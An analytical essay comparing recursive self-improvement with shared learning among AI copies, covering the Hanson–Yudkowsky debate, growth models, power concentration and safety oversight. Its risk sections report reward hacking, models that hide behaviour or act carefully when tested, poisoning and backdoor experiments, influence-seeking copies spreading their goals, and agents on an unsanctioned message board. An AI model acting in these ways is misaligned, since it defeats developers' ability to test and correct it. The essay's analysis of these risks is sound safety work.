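He also doubted that the process would work for long, because a model that trains on its own output gets no new information. Suppose a model answers a question "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" 40 per cent. If it trains on a very large sample of its own answers, the sample contains the same proportions and the model doesn't change. If it trains only on its more likely answer, it moves towards saying "yes" every time and becomes more confident without learning anything.

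A developer could instead let the model think about a problem for a long time and train it only on the final result. Byrnes thought this might help a little. But some of the results would be wrong, training would make the model confident of them, and those errors would lead to others. He expected such a model to get worse over time, and he doubted it could build a subject from nothing, as people did with mathematics.

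Another reader thought this problem applied only to unchecked records. The instances could bring in outside information by running experiments, gathering new data and having people review their work. The reader compared the raw records to the lab notebooks of a million graduate students, which would teach a child very little until someone turned them into papers and then textbooks.

Cursor's experience with Composer supports both views to some extent. Users' reactions gave the model information it couldn't have generated itself, and it improved. But it also learned to exploit gaps in the rewards until Cursor corrected them. The experience of deployed copies can therefore improve their successor, provided that the scores come from outside the model and someone checks them.

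The successor's gains depend on what the fleet was doing. If Opus 10 knows more about insurers, the developer has shared the fleet's knowledge, though slowly. If some of the instances did AI research, Opus 10 might learn from their records to choose better experiments, and it could then help build a better Opus 11. That would be recursive self-improvement, even though the developer collected both kinds of record in the same way and used them in the same training run.

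### Byrnes's FOOM without self-improvement

In his forecast, Byrnes separates the two mechanisms more sharply than Yudkowsky does. "You can have a FOOM without recursive self-improvement," he told Liron. Once someone knows how to build an AI with human-level abilities, they can run it faster and make a million copies that cooperate, and he would already call the result superintelligence. He points out that one human brain design, barely changed since people lived on the African savannah, built all of civilization, and one AI design could do the same faster.

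In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that researchers will eventually find that design, a learning algorithm similar to the human brain's and much simpler and more powerful than language models. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take no more than 30 person-years of research, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions. In both forecasts, the speed of progress depends on how much effort goes into improving AI and how hard AI is to improve. People who expect an explosion from language models think the difficulty will rise steeply but automated research will grow faster. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be low, so progress could be very fast without any increase in effort.

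His copies also differ from Patel's in that they don't need to have worked in every job, because they can learn a new subject whenever they need it. If someone asked them about cryptocurrency and they had never heard of it, they might spend a day reading and experimenting, which at their speed would be months or years of study, and then know more than any human expert. In his account, merging what the copies learn is one of several advantages, along with larger networks, faster thinking and better motivation.

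Byrnes accepts that AI this capable would also be very good at AI research, but he disagrees with Yudkowsky that this research would be the main cause of the explosion. Byrnes thinks it would come too late to matter much, because an AI can't be that good at research until it is already good at almost everything. Self-improvement would only shorten a process that he expects to take two years at most.

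The human brain is good evidence that a fixed learning procedure can achieve a great deal, but weaker evidence about how quickly. If a million copies each thought a hundred times as fast as a person, they would do 100 million years of thinking in a year, about an eightieth of what the world's eight billion people do. Most people don't spend their time on research, so this comparison understates what the copies could achieve. Still, numbers and speed alone wouldn't be enough for them to outpace humanity. Much would depend on how able each copy was and how well the copies worked together.

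### How sharing can tip a research loop

Sharing could matter most among copies that do AI research, even if they never learn another job. In the standard model of research, the growth exponent is p = 1 + λ − β, where λ is lower when researchers duplicate more of each other's work and β is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. Copies that share their results can avoid repeating each other's experiments, which may raise λ.

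To illustrate this with made-up numbers, suppose β is 0.7. If the copies share little and λ is 0.5, p is 0.8, and growth slows down in percentage terms. If sharing raises λ to 0.9, p becomes 1.2, and growth is explosive:

| | Little sharing (λ = 0.5) | Good sharing (λ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent, p | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| Percentage growth rate after a thousandfold gain | A quarter of its starting value | Four times its starting value |
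| Output of 1,000 copies, measured in single copies | 32 | 501 |

As the last row shows, the thousand copies would make about 16 times as much progress with good sharing as with little, even before any of their discoveries improved AI. This benefit is separate from the change in p, which then determines whether the loop accelerates or slows down.

In this example, better sharing makes a slowing loop speed up, even though nobody has made the copies more intelligent or found a better training algorithm. Shared learning would then be an input to RSI, and possibly the decisive one.

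Not every improvement in sharing would have this effect. Suppose a shared database prevents half of all wasted experiments, whether the developer runs ten copies or ten thousand. Research speeds up by the same factor in both cases, so k rises but λ doesn't. To raise λ, sharing has to help large fleets proportionally more than small ones. This is possible because a large fleet has more duplicated work to avoid. But large groups of agents also send more messages per agent than small groups do, and reading those messages takes time away from research.

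Sharing can also make duplication worse. A copy that reports a failed experiment can save the others from repeating it, but if all the copies merge their weights every night, they may favor the same ideas and choose the same next experiment. Copies of one model already tend to suggest similar solutions, and merging would remove some of the differences they had gained from separate work. A developer could avoid this by assigning different problems to different copies, or by sharing results without merging weights. The best arrangement for copies doing research may therefore be quite different from the best one for copies doing billing, where consistency is useful.

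*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* has another example of how sharing affects growth. Ord supposes that each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the population of researchers grows, because each one benefits a little from the others' work. If this benefit rises with the logarithm of the population, the growth equation becomes:

dA/dt = kA log A

Here A is the number of AI researchers. Its logarithm grows exponentially, so a population that went from 10 to 100 in the first year would reach 10,000 in the second and 100 million in the third. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite in a finite time. If nobody benefited from anyone else's work, the equation would be dA/dt = kA. With the same k, which is about 0.69 a year if the logarithm is natural, the population would only double each year. Ord warns that the benefit from others' work is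 so weak here that it could easily be cancelled if ideas get harder to find or researchers get in each other's way.

Nobody has measured λ for a large fleet of AI researchers with and without sharing. A developer could measure it by giving the same research problems to groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies, letting half the groups share their results, and comparing how quickly progress rose with group size. The result would be direct evidence about whether p is above 1.

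### Slower, lower or more dependent

Shared learning may be a weaker route to superhuman AI than RSI, but the evidence is different for each sense of "weaker".

Shared learning is probably slower than recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the long run, but it could easily be faster at first. A fleet can merge its lessons every night, while a new leading model takes months to train, and the first thousand copies in a job learn a great deal on their first day. After that, each extra copy adds less. RSI has diminishing returns too, but better research can offset them by making the next round of research more productive. If p for the research loop is above 1, the loop will eventually overtake a fleet with a fixed learning procedure. If p is below 1, both processes slow down, and which one does better depends on how much each can achieve before slowing. Byrnes's forecast is an exception, because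 his fixed learner would be so good that it would need very little time.

Whether shared learning has a lower ceiling than self-improvement depends on what the copies are allowed to do. A fleet that only does existing jobs can't learn much beyond those jobs. If it also does research, it can create new experience, as people have done for thousands of years without redesigning their brains. Some ceiling would remain. Chimpanzees probably couldn't discover calculus however much experience they shared, and some ideas may be similarly out of reach for any AI with a fixed learning procedure. An AI that can change its learning procedure doesn't have this limit, and it can keep the old procedure if the new one is worse, so with equal access to experience its ceiling is at least as high.

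A self-improving AI and a fleet of copies that share what they learn might not have access to the same information. An AI that improves itself inside a data centre may lack information that people never wrote down, such as how a particular hospital's staff handle a disputed bill. It could become a brilliant researcher and still do worse at that job than an ordinary learner who had spent a month there. For work like this, the self-improver's best performance could remain below the fleet's until it got some practice, though it would presumably need less practice than the fleet did.

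Shared learning depends more on the outside world than recursive self-improvement does. If every employer cancelled its contract, a fleet that learned only from its jobs would stop learning, while copies doing AI research could keep running experiments. If the developer instead lost its supply of new chips, the fleet could keep learning from its existing jobs, but the copies doing research would soon be short of computing power.

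## Whether the gains stay with one project

The copies in a fleet usually belong to one developer, so that developer benefits when they pool what they learn, which can concentrate power. Rival developers also share knowledge with each other, on purpose when they publish research or release a model's weights, and by accident when staff change jobs. This spreads power, because a company that has fallen behind can use what the leader found.

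In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky contrasts species with countries. Early humans kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because none of their genetic improvements could spread to chimpanzees. Countries rarely pull away from each other like that. China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year at the time and Australia's by about 3, because China could easily import knowledge that others had already produced. A self-improving AI project might resemble either case.

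### Hanson's case for shared growth

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts from Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2008 argument. Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses its tools to build better tools. It keeps its main improvements secret until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

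The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962, Engelbart proposed that people use computers to build tools that would help improve each other. Six years later, his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

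He expected the same of AI. In his view, a mind's ability comes largely from accumulated "content", which includes habits of attention as well as facts. New technologies tend to start in many incompatible styles and then settle on a standard one. Developers who share a standard can also share improvements, and loners who start from scratch rarely beat them. On this view, AI could still bring very rapid growth, but it would happen across the whole economy.

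Hanson also lists conditions that affect how far a winner gets ahead. The gap tends to be small when information leaks, competitors share standards, and firms depend on each other for supplies. It tends to be large when success depends on a few crucial design choices, or when an early winner can easily seize resources and defend them. Farming and industry produced much smaller gaps than the origin of life, and Hanson attributes this mainly to information leaking more easily by then.

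Yudkowsky agreed with the list but added that it also matters how quickly a project's output improves the project itself. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. That is a fair reply to the UberTool story, since a better mouse didn't improve the engineers' brains. It doesn't answer Hanson's point about content, because an AI that rewrites itself may still need thousands of small insights that other people have.

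The two men also disagreed about how much one project would have to grow. Hanson measured capability by the total useful work a system could do. By that measure, the world's population is about ten orders of magnitude ahead of one person. He guessed that an AI starting far below one person would need to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Yudkowsky thought a project would take some years to reach a critical point, after which growing by two to six orders of magnitude would be enough for it to develop molecular nanotechnology.

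Hanson hasn't changed his mind much. In a passage from his later book *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser quotes, he compares the local explosion to "a super-villain comic book plot" and argues that high-level design had made only a modest difference to performance in sixty years of AI research.

### Yudkowsky's case for a local explosion

Yudkowsky replied that AIs of different designs would find it hard to trade what they had learned. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of an apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are in effect "written in a different language". He expected this to be a problem even for two AIs running the same code. He thought it would usually be easier to give another AI the raw data and let it learn from that itself.

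Improvements to an AI's code would be hard to trade for the same reason. An AI could modify its own code much more easily than adapt the modification for a different design. AIs that could understand and adapt each other's improvements would already be able to do AI theory, and Yudkowsky would expect one of them to have gone FOOM by then.

Yudkowsky made an exception for AIs of one "code-clade", a family built on the same code and designed to trade what they learn. Patel's fleet fits this description well. If Yudkowsky was right about both the barrier and the exception, lessons would spread quickly among one company's copies and slowly to everyone else's, so shared learning would help concentrate the gains.

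In 2013, Yudkowsky described two extremes of an intelligence explosion. In a very local explosion, a few secretive projects use incompatible designs, and one finds a basic improvement that the others lack. Its nearest rival may be only seven days behind, but the leader improves so much in that time that it can shut the rival down. In a very global explosion, many similar AIs sell each other their discoveries, each gets most of its improvements from outside, and nobody can solve 90 per cent of a hard problem before somebody else has solved 88 per cent.

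Yudkowsky leaned towards the local extreme, mainly because he expected the returns from self-improvement to be large enough to outweigh everything else. In his deliberately implausible example, an AI finds a simple trick that makes it superintelligent five seconds later. The runner-up is unlikely to find the trick in the same five seconds, and the leader has no reason to sell it at any price. He did concede to Hanson that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their programmers shared algorithms, and this moved him significantly towards thinking that a global explosion was "not completely unthinkable".

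A global intelligence explosion could still leave humans out. New algorithms can't easily run on human brains, so AIs that traded with each other might gain little by trading with them. Yudkowsky compares humanity in this scenario to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment.

Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, offers a small model of an AI that can either improve itself or trade. Its intelligence rises with S^α H^β, where S is software that it has to write for itself and H is hardware that it can buy. The exponents α and β say how much each one matters. The AI spends a share A of its effort on software and the rest on earning money for hardware. Its intelligence grows fastest when:

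A = α / (α + β)

If software and hardware matter equally, the AI should spend half its effort on each, however expensive hardware is. If software matters three times as much (α = 3β), the AI should spend three-quarters of its effort on software, and it looks more like Yudkowsky's isolated self-improver. But the model assumes that nobody can buy the software. If developers publish their algorithms or license them for a fee, a rival can assemble a leading AI whenever it's profitable, and Hoffman thinks a single winner becomes unlikely. So a strong improvement loop keeps one project ahead only if the project can also keep its discoveries to itself.

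### How the predictions have fared

About fifteen years after the debate began, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the incidental predictions the two men had made, by asking whose followers would have been more surprised by what happened. Hanson came out a little ahead. The table states each prediction as Yudkowsky would have put it and adds how it looks in late 2026:

| Prediction | Original scoring | Late 2026 |
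|---|---|---|
| Hand-entered facts, as in Cyc, are a poor route to AI | Yudkowsky was right | No change |
| AI will come before computer emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| AIs will find it hard to exchange what they have learned | Hanson was right | Each was partly right |
| Improvements to one AI will do little for others | Hanson was right | Hanson, though companies keep more secret |
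| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson was right | Hanson, so far |
| The right design matters more than human knowledge | Unclear | Hanson, by a little |

The verdict on exchanging knowledge is the most doubtful and matters most for whether gains stay with one project. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Hanson because almost everyone now uses neural networks, mostly Transformers, and developers often reuse one network's internal representations in another. Developers can even average the weights of two image generators that started from the same model. A commenter objected that language models can learn from each other's outputs but can't usefully exchange anything internal, and that developers mostly train new models without reusing the old ones.

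The evidence since then supports both of them. Cursor trained Grok 4.6 partly on text that AI models had written, and different kinds of agents have learned from each other's written experience. But in both cases the AIs pass on text, and each has to do its own learning, roughly as Yudkowsky expected. He was wrong to think this would keep the gains local, because text turned out to carry much of what a model knows, and anyone who can use a rival's model can collect text from it.

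Hanson's point about shared improvements has held up better. A better Transformer helps with language, speech and images, whichever company invents it. But secrecy has grown. Anthropic cut parts of METR's report to avoid helping other developers, which suggests that discoveries still transfer easily between companies and that Anthropic doesn't want them to.

Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's. The 2012 breakthrough in image recognition that began the current era of AI depended on graphics chips that let researchers train a much larger network. The computing power behind leading models then doubled about every six months until 2020, and today's leading models still need huge data centres. Yudkowsky's estimate was about what is possible, so it could yet prove correct, but his followers would have been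 surprised by how AI developed.

It is harder to judge who was right about the value of human knowledge. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as strong support for his view. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to progress quickly without human content. Language models, which are far more general, learned from a large share of everything people have written, but they have since gone beyond it, as OpenAI's agents did when they resolved the Navier–Stokes problem.

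Another commenter thought the clearest results were on other questions, crediting Yudkowsky with expecting AI to come soon and be very general, and Hanson with expecting huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world. Both judgements look stronger now. In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to replace a person in biology research could also learn many other jobs, whereas he took Hanson to expect a large population of specialists. Leading companies now offer one general model for almost everything, and Patel's fleet would also need such a model.

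These results don't show what will happen once AI can improve itself without much human help. People did most of the research behind them, and people move between companies and talk to each other. AI systems doing research inside one company's data centre don't have to do either.

### Patel on imitation and lock-in

Patel has argued both that shared learning won't produce a runaway leader and that it will make leading more valuable. In December 2025, he compared continual learning to earlier abilities that developers improved gradually. He expected one company to release an early version and its rivals to work out how it operated by using it, then soon have slightly better versions. He also expected diminishing returns, with the second thousand copies in a job learning less than the first thousand.

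He added that people had predicted runaway leads before, expecting companies to pull ahead because they had more users to learn from or because their models could write training data for the next ones. Instead, the top three companies kept changing places every month or so. Patel wasn't sure why, but suggested that they hire each other's staff, hear rumours and take apart each other's products. But if a company suddenly had a complete solution to continual learning, he said, it would be "game set match", a phrase he takes from Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft.

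By August 2026 Patel was stressing the advantages of being ahead. He argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the best model would attract the hardest and most useful work, learn from it and become better still. Customers would also find it harder to leave. Today a programmer can start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's. Once a model has spent months learning how a firm works, switching would be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a replacement, so the model's developer could charge a lot more.

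These positions can both hold, because a rival can copy a method without getting the experience that the leader gathered with it. The leader's advantage then grows only if customers respond strongly enough to quality. Suppose an AI's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of its experience, as in the simple model of job learning, and the leader has four times as much experience as its rival. The leader then makes errors half as often, but it has to win four times as much new work as the rival to keep its fourfold advantage. The gap widens if the lower error rate attracts more work than that, and the rival catches up if it attracts less.

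Diminishing returns make the second outcome more likely over time. Customers would notice the difference between error rates of 4 and 8 per cent, but in most jobs they might not care about the difference between 0.04 and 0.08 per cent. So learning from deployment could give a company a lead that grows in the first year or two but matters much less later, unless it had already driven the company's rivals out of business.

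Lock-in keeps a leader's customers from leaving, but it also keeps other companies' customers from joining the leader. If three developers each had a third of the market when switching became expensive, all three might keep earning high profits and learning from their own customers. Patel's argument therefore points to a few entrenched companies, and to a single winner only if one company has most of the market by then.

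The need to deploy also makes it harder to pull ahead in secret. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but released it to the public only in June. Patel notes that if models learned mainly from deployment, Anthropic would have lost four months of learning, and a competitor with a worse model could have used the time to overtake it. A company that relies on customers to improve its AI has to release its best model, which lets rivals study it, while one that relies on internal research can keep its best model hidden.

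Patel also expects AIs to become more different from each other as they gain separate experience. He counts fewer than five prominent AI minds today, all trained on roughly the same data. If he is right, lessons may become harder to move between companies, as Yudkowsky expected, though some could still spread through text.

### Who would hold power

Forethought describes three kinds of intelligence explosion, depending on which improvement loops it needs. AI might improve only its own software. It might also have to design better chips, or design them and then build more factories to make them. The chances below are Forethought's rough estimates that progress would accelerate after full automation, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war. Forethought doesn't discuss an explosion driven by deployment, so the last row is an extension of its comparison:

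| Explosion | Chance of acceleration | Who controls it | Countries most involved | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | About 50 per cent | Owners of existing AI chips and algorithms | The US | Potentially very high |
| Software and chip technology | About 75 per cent | The same owners, with some influence from chip suppliers | The US, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands | Lower |
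| Software, chip technology and chip production | About 90 per cent | The same owners, chip suppliers and much of industry | The US and its allies, China, the Gulf states and many others | Lowest |
| Learning from deployment | No estimate | Developers, with some influence from employers and regulators | Countries with leading developers, and large economies that let AI do the work | High if most employers use one developer's model |

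A software explosion concentrates power because it needs little from anyone else. Whoever starts with the most chips and the best algorithms can improve fastest, and Forethought thinks one country or even one company could get very far ahead. Each additional feedback loop, whether in chip technology or chip production, makes the project depend on others who can refuse to cooperate, such as a Dutch firm that makes chip-making machines or a government that controls mines and power stations.

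Employers would have similar influence over a fleet, since it couldn't learn a job that nobody gave it. But there are far more employers than chip-makers, so each has less bargaining power. A hospital that refused to let copies learn from its work would barely slow the fleet down, and might lose access to the best model. A handful of developers may therefore end up controlling knowledge drawn from the whole economy. Governments could do more than a single employer, by limiting what developers may learn from work done in their countries or by requiring them to share what they learn.

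One kind of explosion could also lead to another. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows, and further rapid progress has to wait for better chips and more factories. The company that led on software would then have to bargain with chip-makers, and its rivals would have time to catch up. Forethought expects AI to learn chip technology later than software, partly because experts pass on much of the relevant knowledge in person. AI copies that worked beside those experts could pick up that knowledge, so shared learning could help with this next stage.

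### How quickly open models catch up

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, give some indication of how fast gains spread now. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its index of test scores. The gap is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag at three months.

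The lag is longer on some tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 sets of tests and finds a gap of four to six months on public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers may tune their models to public questions, so the longer gap is probably closer to the real difference in ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity.

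These figures start from the day a closed model becomes public. If the leader has already used the model internally for four months, as Anthropic did with Mythos, an open model that matches it four months after release arrives about eight months after the leader first had that ability. That is still a short lead for most industries, and it supports Hanson's view that information about AI leaks quickly.

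Leaks spread some advantages more than others. Downloading a model costs almost nothing, but running a million copies takes a data centre, so open weights do little to weaken the chip owners who would control a software explosion. Open developers could also miss out on learning from deployment, because people who run a downloaded model on their own computers needn't send back records of its work. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies an area where closed developers could pull ahead, possibly by training directly on user feedback.

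A lag of a few months would also matter more if progress sped up. If research ran ten times as fast, a rival four months behind would be missing 40 months of progress at the old pace. AI might also help the rival copy faster, which would shorten the lag. But Forethought thinks AI progress could conceivably reach a hundred times its recent pace eventually, and at that speed the seven-day lead in Yudkowsky's local explosion would equal almost two years of progress at the recent pace.

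## What each process would mean for catastrophic risk

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) could make AI far more capable inside a company before safety researchers are ready or outsiders notice. Shared learning would probably be easier to see, because the copies would get better at their jobs in front of customers. But the model would keep changing after its safety tests, and one bad lesson could reach every copy overnight.

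### Progress that outruns safety work

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives four reasons to think RSI could be extremely dangerous. One is that it would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, deliberation within companies, or society's ability to respond. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that safety research could fall behind because safety is harder to measure. Researchers can time a program to check whether an AI has made it faster, but if a new model misbehaves less in tests, it may be safer or it may only be better at hiding what it does.

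Automated research can help with safety too. The Claude agents in Anthropic's April experiment made rapid progress on a safety problem, although people had first reduced the problem to improving a single score. OpenAI hopes that its automated researcher will work on safety, but warns that "we cannot assume" safety will keep pace.

Lawmaking is harder to speed up. Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass a law on AI. If recursive self-improvement made progress ten times as fast, AI would advance as much in those two years as it would have in twenty at the old pace. As Ord points out, a steady speed-up like this would be dangerous even without an intelligence explosion.

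Ord also warns that a single misaligned AI, one with goals its developers didn't intend, could deliberately corrupt all its successors. A harmless case suggests how a trait can also pass between generations by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, mentioned goblins and gremlins increasingly often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, a reward used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. That personality accounted for only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes.

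OpenAI had seen no drop in test scores that would have revealed the habit. People noticed it because goblins are conspicuous. A hidden goal would be much harder to spot, especially if the AI that had it was also helping to write its successor's tests.

Larger jumps between models would also remove the chance to learn from milder failures. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after a security incident involving its own agents. It then began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. If RSI made each model vastly more capable than the last, the first serious failure might come from a model that people could no longer stop.

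Ord's remaining concern is that RSI would turn a small lead into a large one. This would concentrate power and give a company's managers a stronger reason not to pause, because the faster progress is, the further the company falls behind when it pauses.

Ord's possible restrictions include limits on how much capability may rise in a month, compulsory pauses at certain levels, and bans on some kinds of recursive self-improvement. A monthly limit would give safety researchers and legislators more time. But it would do little about a misaligned AI that was influencing its successor, unless people used the time to check what the AI had contributed to that successor.

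### A model that changes after its tests

Customers would see some of the failures of shared learning as well as its gains. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, while users trying to get work done are less forgiving. Cursor can treat each attempt to game the rewards as a bug report.

But users rarely report behaviour they like. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from how satisfied its users are. When it refuses a risky request, some users reply, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. The assistant learns that giving way usually turns out well. After thousands of conversations it refuses much less often, even though nobody has attacked it, and few users would complain.

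The assistant's safety training is stored in the same weights that change as it learns, so it can forget its caution as it can forget an old skill. Its developer also has less control over what it learns, because that depends on the work customers give it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with how jobs change people. For example, employees who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time.

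An agent's behavior can drift even if its weights stay fixed. *Your Agent May Misevolve (2025)* reports that agents can become less safe just by accumulating memories of earlier tasks. In one test, an agent's safety remained stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60, so testing it at round 50 would have revealed nothing wrong.

Public use may also give less warning than it seems to. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it plausible that companies will keep their least restricted learners mostly in-house and release tested snapshots to the public. That would protect customers from untested changes, but outsiders would see the gains only when a new snapshot came out.

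### When every copy has the same flaw

Copies that share weights can all fail at once. Suppose each of 1,000 workers has a 1 per cent chance of making a particular serious mistake on a given day. If the workers are people who make mistakes independently, about ten of them will make it, and the chance that they all will is practically zero. If they are copies with the same flaw, facing the same situation, there may be a 1 per cent chance that all 1,000 make it together. The average is ten mistakes a day in both cases, but an economy can cope with ten at once much more easily than a thousand. Real copies would fall between these two cases, because they share flaws but do different work.

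An attacker could plant such a flaw on purpose. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests usually miss it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. To the training data they added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the data.

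They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model with a trigger that made it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. If this holds for a fleet, adding more honest copies wouldn't dilute a fixed number of bad records. Further training on clean data did slowly weaken one of the backdoors. The behaviours were fairly simple and the models much smaller than today's best, so the figure of 250 may not apply to subtler behaviours.

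Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether an ordinary user could change a model for everyone using only prompts and ratings. They used a model with seven billion weights and a training set of 2,000 examples, a tenth of them malicious. The model chose the false one of two statements about an invented animal 65 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent. In a test with false financial news, mixing 100 malicious examples with 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34 to 73 per cent.

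The false facts had much less effect when the model answered in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 examples were malicious, it gave the false claim in only 16 per cent of its answers. Bad habits carried over better. A model trained to prefer an insecure way of writing code used it in 60 per cent of open-ended solutions. This is worrying for companies that train coding models on users' reactions, though they may filter their data in ways that Hillel and colleagues couldn't test.

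Harmful traits might also spread through data that looks innocent. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from unrelated material. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to love an animal and had it continue 10,000 sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then fine-tuned a student on them. When the animal was the wolf, the rate at which the student named wolves rose from about 9 per cent to as much as 50 per cent.

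The effect fell to about 13 per cent when the researchers removed the standing instructions that the student had seen in training, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of a small added set. This is fairly reassuring for a fleet that updates all its weights, as Composer does. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so the effect may have more than one cause.

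A model made by combining weights directly may inherit a backdoor from a single compromised contributor, according to *From Parameters to Feature Space (2026)*. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models (2026)* cites earlier work in which models that were harmless separately formed a backdoored one when merged. A developer who merged a fleet every night would therefore have to test the merged model as well as the separate copies.

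Values can spread across copies without an attacker if some are better at spreading than others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites an argument by Alex Mallen that a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that goal on to later copies, while a copy without such a goal has no reason to spread its values. Shared memories or weights would give the influence-seeking copy a direct way to pass on its goal. Agents can also share information without weight updates, as OpenAI agents did on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

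The same channels can spread corrections, but only for problems that somebody notices. If one copy misbehaves in an unfamiliar situation, the developer can retrain the shared model and fix every copy within hours, which no employer can do with people.

### What would reveal each process

The signs of RSI, such as a sharp fall in generation times or faster research of the kind METR measured at Anthropic, are mostly inside companies. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, and how often AIs subvert the research process. Companies could test Ord's concern about safety falling behind by comparing how much AI speeds up safety research and capability research. Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, so governments might collect them confidentially and perhaps combine them into industry totals.

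*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warns that even good data may not settle whether an intelligence explosion is coming, because experts who disagree make different assumptions about how AI research works and can read the same data differently. CSET still wants more data, because the evidence now depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. OpenAI says the law should require it and other developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

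For shared learning, an inspector would first ask how often the weights change. At Composer's fastest rate of one version every five hours, a model would go through about 1,750 versions in a year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version evaluators tested, and retesting it whenever it exceeds that limit. It also suggests keeping detailed logs of what the model learned, which could help investigators trace a harmful change. However, a model that learns from everything may also learn from the tests, and behave carefully only when it recognizes one.

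In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues say that re-testing a general-purpose model after every update is infeasible. They would instead put the model through long periods of simulated use before release, stopping its learning at intervals to test it. The results would help predict how the released model will change.

Such predictions could fail, as long-range weather forecasts do, because tiny differences in experience may lead to very different behaviour. The simulation might also miss states that real users would bring about. Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend building in ways to pause a model's learning or return it to an earlier version.

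### Inspections and checks before release

Many proposed rules assume that a developer finishes a model, checks it and then releases it. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that the moment between training and release will mean little once models change every day. He suggests that governments wanting safety evaluations inspect developers every month or quarter instead. He also thinks it's unwise to settle the rules now, when nobody knows what the technology will look like in a year. Lawfare, a website on law and security, makes the milder point that policymakers assessing today's proposals should consider that models may keep learning.

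Patel is right that one check isn't enough for a model that changes daily. But at Composer's fastest rate, a model would go through about 440 versions between quarterly inspections, so developers would also need automatic tests in between. Cursor already runs such tests before releasing each version, so checks before release are possible even with frequent updates, although there is little time for thorough ones.

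There are good reasons to keep a fuller check before a new model's first release. A dangerous ability could do harm before the first inspection, and if the developer publishes the weights, no inspector can recall downloaded copies. For now, most models' weights also stay fixed during use, so the model tested before release is the one customers get.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues for testing even earlier, because before the public has access to a powerful model, someone inside the company could misuse it, thieves could steal its weights, or the model itself could be misaligned. CSET notes that companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them. A model could therefore help build its successor without undergoing a release check, and inspections that covered only products on the market would miss it.

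A fixed inspection timetable would also work poorly for RSI. If progress became ten times as fast, each quarterly inspection would have to cover what used to be two and a half years of progress. Inspectors could instead visit whenever a developer finished training a major new model, or whenever its models' test scores had risen by a set amount, so that inspections became more frequent as progress sped up.
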